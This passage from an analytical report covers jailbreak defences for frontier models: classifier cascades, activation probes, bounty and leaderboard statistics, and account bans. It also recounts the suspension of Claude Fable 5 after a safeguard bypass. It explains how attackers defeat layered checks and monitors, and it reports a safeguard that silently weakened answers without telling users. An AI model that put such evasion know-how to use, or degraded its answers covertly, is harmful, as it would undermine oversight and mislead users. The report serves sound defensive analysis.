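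To compare the designs, the researchers again offered bounties, this time for getting answers to eight questions. They counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in about 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One of the two found against the exchange classifier also got all eight, after 100 hours.

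### The two-stage cascade

To reduce the cost, Anthropic adopted a cascade, an arrangement like OpenAI's in which a cheap classifier decides what a more expensive one has to read. The average cost per exchange is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first classifier, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the share of exchanges that reach the second.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third as expensive to run as the second, which was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running it on every exchange. The first classifier does the easier job but accounts for about 77% of the average cost.

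The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. The updated second classifier and better engineering account for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 from running the classifiers in a cascade.

The first classifier can have a high false positive rate, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier for a closer check. The service refuses a harmless exchange only if both classifiers wrongly flag it. The drawback is that a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier misses it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attack that gets past the weak first classifier never reaches the stronger second one. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal tests, but attacks that nobody has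 tried yet might still get past it.

### The activation probe

As a language model processes each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small text classifier that takes these numbers as input. Claude already computes them to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation.

For each token t, Anthropic's probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds the results:

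z_t = W · a_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here a_t contains the activations from all of Claude's layers, W contains the weights, and b is a constant. z_t is the probe's logit, and p_t is that logit converted to a probability of harm. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 basic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

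To keep one unusual token from ending a harmless answer, the researchers trained the probe on the average logit of 16 neighbouring tokens:

average_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 harmless tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 12. That one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average of all 16 is −3, which gives less than 5%. If all 16 tokens had logits of 2, the probability would be 88%.

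In use, the system replaces this window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens instead of 16.

The researchers also changed how much each token counts in training. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for this shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. The new method weights each token in proportion to e raised to the power of its average logit, so a token with an average of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −4. Training then applies almost no penalty when the probe scores the opening of a harmful answer as harmless, but a large one when it raises a confident false alarm.

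On about 7,000 exchanges collected from earlier testers, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the cascade's first classifier and almost as well as its second. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

It is less clear whether probes are harder to fool. Anthropic says they are, because an attacker who can manipulate Claude's answer will find it much harder to manipulate its activations. The argument is plausible, because Claude has to decode a disguised request before it can answer, and the decoded meaning may show up in the activations. But the 7,000 exchanges came from people attacking other classifiers. In the earlier work, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

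Google DeepMind's results support some caution about probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, because averaging over thousands of harmless tokens can hide a brief harmful passage. Probes that used the highest scores instead worked better. Google has since deployed probes for Gemini, but the researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Their probes monitor only the user's input, so this result may not fully apply to probes that also monitor the answer.

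### The combined score

The final system uses the probe as the first stage of a cascade and a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second. The probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final logit is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75, or a 68% probability of harm. If a disguise lowers the classifier's logit to −6, the final logit is −1.05 and the probability falls to 26%. An extreme but wrong logit from one component can therefore outweigh a correct but less extreme logit from the other.

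Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works because they tend to make different mistakes. On the earlier testers' exchanges, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Adding the probe therefore helped much more than adding another language model. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to measure success, which normally makes a result look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

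In Google's cascade, Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The probe alone clears cases below the lower threshold and flags those above the higher one, and a language model decides the rest. With the language model deciding about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic's probe can also clear an exchange by itself, but Anthropic's system needs the second classifier's score before it refuses one.

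In the month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. If the probe takes no compute and the second stage takes one unit per exchange, the average is 0.055 units, about an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a flag.

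### How strong the evidence for improvement is

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first row is their 2026 version of the original design, with its compute set at 100. The last column gives 95% intervals calculated from their counts.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals in normal use | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
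|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but how much it reduces refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, relative to the 0.38% measured in 2025. Compared with the 2026 version of the old design, the drop is about a third, and the cascade without the probe refused even fewer requests than the final system.

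The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are so small. The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. If λ is the number of vulnerabilities one would expect on average, the chance of finding two or fewer is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For a count of two, the upper limit on λ is 7.22, where the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.24, where the chance of finding two or more is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 226 thousand queries gives a range of about 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand for the exchange classifier. For a count of 13, the limits are 6.92 and 22.23, and dividing them by 695 thousand queries gives about 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

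The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also compatible with no improvement. The exchange classifier received about 24.5% of the combined queries. If both systems were equally vulnerable, it would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. Testers would need roughly two million queries against each system to reliably detect a halving of the rate.

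The evidence for improvement is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old design. If the old and new designs were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the newer systems would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. This suggests a real improvement, but the calculation assumes that each discovery was independent. One skilled tester can find several related techniques, so the true uncertainty is larger.

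The tests also differed in ways that can't be adjusted for. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and first cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the difference in models to matter much, because earlier work found that the classifier largely determines how well the system resists attack. When testing the two cascades, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may resist attack better than the rates suggest.

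The discovery times are just as hard to interpret. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, which the researchers describe as the longest time to a first vulnerability among the four systems. But because there was only one discovery, 30 hours is also the final system's average, which is slightly worse than the two-stage cascade's average of 33 hours.

A bounty programme also reveals only the jailbreaks its participants find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade without the probe. One version of Cunningham and colleagues' abstract presents that cascade as the production system and says the testing "demonstrate[s] protection against universal jailbreaks". However, a footnote in the full paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

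The final system had a similar record in January 2026, when testers had found no universal jailbreak after an estimated 1,736 hours. By May, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic had used an automated attack from the UK institute to get past the deployed classifiers on most of the harmful biology prompts they tried.

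## Independent tests that price a jailbreak

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has jailbroken every model it has tried to break, but that some models took much longer than others. Davies was describing his own team's work. If experts can break every safeguard, testing only whether a safeguard can be broken does not help compare them. Independent testers have therefore begun to measure how many hours of expert work, queries or dollars a jailbreak takes.

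The time and money needed to break a safeguard determine who can attack it. A safeguard that takes a specialist a week to break may stop a lone novice, even if it would not stop a government laboratory. But the hours needed depend on who is doing the work, and query fees don't include wages or the accounts an attacker loses.

### Four models and 1,500 attacks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, began ranking AI models by how much it would cost to jailbreak them. The first edition of *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

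They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program picked 1,000 of these at random. An experienced tester put together the other 500, choosing techniques that tend to work. Each attack sends fixed text, sometimes with a fixed follow-up message, and does not adapt to the model's answers.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tried every attack on 8 requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

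There were half as many expert attacks as random ones, but they included more universal jailbreaks. For Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks (385) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random attacks (63). For Gemini, the figures were 46% (231) and 2% (18). Neither set included a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From test results to dollars

The simplest way to price a jailbreak is to divide the query fees by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For the random attacks, this comes to about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies that the team spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

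This average can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found for Grok may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests attacks one at a time and stops at the first success. This attacker screens each attack on 8 requests and, if at least half succeed, confirms it on 103 in total. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

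cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × r

Here c is the average fee per attempt, s the share of attacks that pass the screen, N the number of attacks in the pool, and W the number expected to pass both tests. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if they are near-copies.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of attacks pass the screen. Testing one attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs 35 cents. If 20 of 1,000 attacks would pass both tests, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one, which costs $17.50. If the successful attacks overlap enough to make r equal to 2, the cost doubles to $35.

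By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology, where the team found none. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran the full test on every attack would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. The prices therefore depend heavily on how efficiently the attacker tests, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting the researchers tried.

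FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents the result more dramatically, claiming that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this for biology. The announcement also gives a price of $24 for Grok's cyber domain and calls it the weakest. The order of the domains depends on how the price is calculated, because by the second method cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

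### What "more than $14,200" means

If no attack in the pool works, the formula has no finite answer, so the researchers calculate a lower bound instead. Suppose a share q of all possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is about

e^(−1000q)

This falls to 5% when 1000q is about 3. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would need at least 333 tries on average. Timm and colleagues estimate that such a search would cost $14,200 or more.

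The bound applies only to an attacker who searches the same pool in the same way. It is identical for all twelve combinations of model and domain in which the team found no successful attacks, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. A test with twice as many attacks and no successes would roughly double the bound, although the models would be no safer.

A jailbreak outside the pool may be much cheaper. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 in queries and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 for about $210. The attack saw only whether each attempt was blocked. Those fees exclude months of development, and both companies have since added specific defences. But once someone has built the right tool, the query fees for a jailbreak can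 fall to a few hundred dollars.

### Why biology held

None of the 1,500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Grok and Gemini failed in every other domain, so the most likely explanation for their resistance in biology is a separate check on requests. Timm and colleagues also sent all their requests without a jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model wrote anything. The table shows these rates, averaged over two equal sets of requests, next to the cost for the attacker who screens first.

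| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked in advance | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Both companies block most biology requests in advance and much less in the other domains, which suggests they have built a dedicated check for biology. But advance blocking alone does not explain how hard a domain is to jailbreak. Chemistry was the cheapest domain to jailbreak on Grok, even though the service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked only about 1% of them, yet no attack on chemistry worked, presumably because refusal training or later checks stopped the rest. Claude Fable 5's service blocked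 every request in all five domains.

The biology result is also less certain than it looks, because the team used automated graders to decide which attempts succeeded. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. In biology, they missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. If they missed a third of harmful answers at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold.

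The misses may be mostly borderline answers, in which case a strong attack would score higher. The threshold was also reachable, since the expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But a few strong biology jailbreaks could have gone uncounted.

### A minimum standard and the weakest model

FAR.AI also turned its collection of techniques into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must prevent any known or easily discovered combination of those techniques from reliably eliciting help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues argue that if a model fails, its security is not state-of-the-art, because other developers already use publicly described defences that stop these attacks. They add that passing does not make a model secure.

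Their recommendations include checking requests and answers independently, in the context of the whole conversation, and monitoring the model's activations. They also suggest monitoring the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. A user can ask for the final answer in code, but the model doesn't need to follow the user's style requests in its private reasoning, so harmful content may be easier to recognise there.

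The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which respond to each refusal. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the standard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 models with single messages and with attacks that continued over several turns. The attack success rate rose from 2.2% with single messages to 11.2% over several turns for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. Amazon's three Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages.

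Developers may also learn to pass the test without making their systems much more secure. Timm and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities this easy to find are also easy to patch. A developer could generate thousands of combinations and train a checker on them. IBM probably trained its Granite models on the published jailbreak that they detected only in its original wording. FAR.AI says it has withheld some attacks, which a later edition could use to test whether an improvement extends beyond the known techniques.

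FAR.AI argues that attackers who fail with one model will try another, so safety depends on the least protected capable model they can access. That model is probably not one of the four. FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, to write many of its harmful requests and the grading criteria. AISI found in mid-2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another open model performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If this holds in other fields, safeguards on closed models mainly restrict access to capabilities that open models don't yet have.

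### What specialists achieve in hours

AISI measures how hard a model is to jailbreak by how long its own specialists take to do it, which Davies calls a "pretty rough metric". For one model, the specialists needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. They jailbroke another model in ten minutes with a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

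Davies attributes such gains mainly to investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers, rather than to more intelligent models. In a public jailbreaking competition, models with higher scores on a science benchmark were only slightly harder to break. Differences in scores explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

Two of OpenAI's models allow a direct comparison between AISI's specialists and FAR.AI's fixed attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

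AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI reproduced these attacks and added defences against them, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. However, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among its 1,500 attacks.

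These results are compatible because the attackers were different. AISI's specialists can study how a particular service responds and design a new attack for it, while FAR.AI tested what someone could achieve with known techniques and no adjustment. If a specialist's time costs $200 an hour, six hours cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound. But few attackers could hire such a specialist, and even fewer have spent years practising on the safeguards of leading companies.

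AISI also has better access than ordinary users. It tests models before release and, at least with Anthropic, has had access to unprotected versions and the classifiers' scores. Timing may account for some of the difference too, since FAR.AI tested both models after OpenAI had responded to AISI's findings. The leaderboard is more informative about opportunists, and AISI's hours about skilled attackers who are prepared to work on one service.

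Developers can now search for jailbreaks on a far larger scale than either group. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost almost 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. If Penligent's summary is right, AISI still found new universal jailbreaks in hours, so a large search budget does not guarantee that a developer will find what a specialist finds.

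Even when a universal jailbreak is expensive, a service may still answer requests it should refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a separate test of the released model's biology safeguards. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. In FAR.AI's test, the same model gave no qualifying answer to any of 72 plain biology requests, even when the team tried each one ten times. The two groups probably differed on which biology requests they considered legitimate and which dangerous.

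Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. AISI can report jailbreaks directly to developers, so the ones it finds tend to get fixed. A jailbreak found by an outsider may go unfixed for longer, which makes it more valuable to an attacker.

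### Single harmful answers from Claude

A universal jailbreak is much harder to find than a single harmful answer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counted single harmful answers from Anthropic's models. It first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects including fraud, hate speech and cyberattacks, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

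All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In one, an uncensored open model rewrote its prompt after each refusal. In the other, it tried once to present the request persuasively. The last two columns leave out attempts that got no answer at all.

| Model | Success, both attacks | Attempts that drew an answer | Rewriting, answered only | Persuasion, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
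| Opus 4.8 | 5.8% | 91% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 2.7% | 56% | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.2% | 76% | 12.1% | 9.5% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst, but Franco used a different attacking model for it, which may explain part of the increase. He trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models. This is consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Claude with fixed combinations.

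Fable 5 resisted the rewriting attack better than Opus 4.8, but its lead almost disappears if we count only the attempts it answered. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from declining to engage. But the attack's success rate over all attempts is more useful for judging a whole service, because a blocked attempt harms nobody. A separate checker may have blocked some of the unanswered attempts, since Fable 5's service blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests before the model wrote anything.

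The study does not model output filters or account monitoring, which Franco says would lower the success rates in real use. It also covers many subjects for which Anthropic has no dedicated weapons classifiers. The study therefore doesn't contradict the leaderboard. An attacker may get hundreds of isolated harmful answers from a model without finding one technique that works on three-quarters of requests about biological weapons.

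Public tests of newer models are scarce. No AISI post title up to late October 2026 mentions a jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A September post covers GPT-6 Astra, but it measures how often the model carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, not how well it resists jailbreaks.

### Making the search itself expensive

Published prices leave out some of the costs a real attacker would face. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that current tests mostly examine the model's own safeguards and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. FAR.AI's formula includes query fees but not the cost of replacing banned accounts. Bans and similar measures can make finding a jailbreak more expensive even if the classifiers stay the same.

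**Account bans.** A ban after a set number of flags turns a budget of queries into a number of accounts:

accounts needed = (queries × share flagged) / flags allowed per account

Suppose an automated search takes 700,000 queries, the checker flags half of them, and the service bans an account after 10 flags. The search produces 350,000 flags and uses up 35,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 queries. If a new account costs $1, the attacker pays $35,000 for accounts, compared with a few hundred dollars for queries. If the service allows 100 flags, the attacker needs only 3,500 accounts.

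The number of queries in this example is close to what AISI's automated attack used, between 660,000 and 800,000 per system. AISI ran the attack against OpenAI on accounts that the company had exempted from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Its price of a few hundred dollars therefore excludes the cost of accounts. The $1 account price in this example is invented, and the real price depends on how hard the service makes it to open an account, for example by requiring a phone number or proof of identity.

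Bans also affect harmless users. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, an ordinary user would collect 10 flags only after about 20,000 queries. But if the checker flags 5% of a biologist's harmless questions, the biologist would reach 10 flags after about 200. A service can reduce this problem by having a person review accounts before banning them, counting only recent flags, or giving vetted researchers separate access. OpenAI lists enforcement against individual users and trust-based access among its safeguards for GPT-5.6.

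**Rate limits.** A limit on queries per account slows searches that cause few flags. If an account can send 1,000 queries a day, a search of 700,000 queries takes one account almost two years, or 100 accounts a week. Rate limits add little to strict bans when the checker flags half the attempts, because the bans would remove those accounts after 20 queries. They are more useful if the attacker can keep most attempts from being flagged. A service cannot set one low limit for everyone, because companies with many customers may legitimately send millions of queries.

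**Batch-level monitoring** looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges or accounts, which can stand out even when no single exchange looks dangerous. An attacker can respond to bans and rate limits by spreading the search for a jailbreak over many accounts, each with only a few flags. Monitoring can link these accounts by detecting, for example, that hundreds of new accounts are sending variations of the same text, or that the checker is blocking half of their queries when its usual rate is one in 2,000.

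AISI recommends this over relying on better classifiers alone, because an automated search can start again whenever a developer patches the previous result. OpenAI says it already has automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any one moment. It gives no figures in its opening summary for how often these systems catch an attacker or wrongly flag a harmless group, such as students pasting the same class assignment.

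Monitoring works best while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who already has a working universal jailbreak may need only a few dozen queries to use it, and those may raise no flags. An attacker might also avoid doing most of the search on the monitored system by practising on a downloaded guard model or buying a jailbreak. A company that immediately deletes customers' conversations would also find it harder to compare them later.

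**Hiding which layer blocked an attempt can make jailbreaks harder to find.** An attacker has to get past the input check, the model's refusal training and the answer checker with the same attempt. If a random variation of an attack has an independent 1% chance of getting past each layer, only one variation in a million gets past all three. If the attacker can see which layer failed and improve the attack against each layer separately, about 300 attempts might be enough. Research on layered safeguards has shown that attackers can defeat them in stages.

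Services often needlessly reveal which layer blocked a request, through different error messages and through timing. A block that arrives before the first word of an answer must have come from the input check. Timm and colleagues could tell these blocks from the model's own refusals on all four services they tested. To hide the layer, a service could use one notice for every kind of block and add a short random delay, but it can't hide that an answer was stopped after part of it appeared on the screen.

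Harmless users would no longer know why they were blocked, but they would still need a way to continue. OpenAI offers a retry on a less capable model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, because GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter cyber safeguards cause more trouble for such users. The service can offer this retry after any block without giving the reason.

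## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone, trained an improved classifier and brought the model back on 1 July. Anthropic doesn't deny that the bypass worked, but disputes that it gave attackers anything new. At the time, the industry and the government had no agreed way to measure whether a bypass did so.

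### The release on 9 June

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to the public and has stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders of important software early access to Anthropic's most capable models.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described separate classifiers that check Fable 5 traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's programming interface blocks flagged requests by default, but that developers can turn on rerouting.

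The tests before launch had mostly gone well. An outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another partner sent single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI's leaderboard later gave a similar result for fixed attacks. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

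Shortly afterwards, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that did not notify users when it took effect. The Decoder reported that Anthropic made the model less effective at answering prompts about building frontier language models, such as setting up the training of a new one, rather than blocking them. Anthropic's methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's activations and slightly adjusting its parameters.

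Hiding a safeguard can slow an automated search for jailbreaks. But a user may unknowingly rely on a deliberately weakened answer, and won't report a false positive that looks like an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic reversed course by 11 June and acknowledged making the "wrong tradeoff", according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Flagged requests then went visibly to Opus 4.8, and the programming interface returned a reason that a developer's software could record. The threshold stayed the same. Tech Jacks Solutions describes the hidden weakening as if it applied to every flagged request, but Anthropic had promised from the start to give notice when it flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or distillation, so the correction probably concerned only prompts about building models.

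### The order of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, had access to the model. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarises. He told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain "information that could be used in cyberattacks". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

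The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export controls to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

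A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply with the order and had heard nothing about a national security threat before then. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

### What the classifiers are meant to block

Whether the bypass was serious depends partly on what the safeguards were supposed to stop. After the model returned, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity use that its classifiers are meant to distinguish.

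| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
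| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. In penetration testing, for example, a company pays someone to break into its own systems. A criminal's request for help with a break-in looks the same as the tester's, and a classifier usually can't tell from the text who is asking or whose permission they have.

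The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The reasoning resembles a comparison of costs. A service that wanted to keep its expected losses low would

block if p > B / (B + H)

where p is the probability that the request is harmful, B is the cost of blocking a harmless request and H is the cost of answering a harmful one. If H is 1,000 times B, blocking makes sense as soon as p exceeds about 0.1%. Of the requests right at that threshold, 999 in 1,000 would be harmless.

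Rerouting makes a wide margin easier to justify, because an answer from Opus 4.8 is better than a refusal. If a rerouted false positive does a fifth as much harm as a refused one, the threshold in this example falls to about 0.02%. This assumes the weaker model's answer would not help an attacker much.

The margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Suppose the classifier blocks scores above 0.2, a request to look for simple flaws scores 0.3, and a request for a working attack scores 0.95. A disguise that lowers both logits by 1 reduces the scores to about 0.14 and 0.87, so only the simple request gets through. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, like this one. It places narrow harmful jailbreaks, which let through one specific dangerous behaviour, between minor and universal ones. Real disguises don't necessarily lower every score equally,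 so the margin protects less against wording that works especially well on dangerous requests.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories is particularly hard for a classifier to learn. Whether a request for Fable 5 to find the flaws in a program is high-risk depends on how well hidden the flaws are and what other models can find. A high-risk request may therefore have the same wording as a lower-risk one. The classifier has to estimate from the code how hard the flaws are to find, or wait for the answer, which probably explains why Anthropic chose to block so much ordinary security work near this boundary.

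### The dispute over severity

Anthropic mainly argues that other models could do everything described in Amazon's report. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

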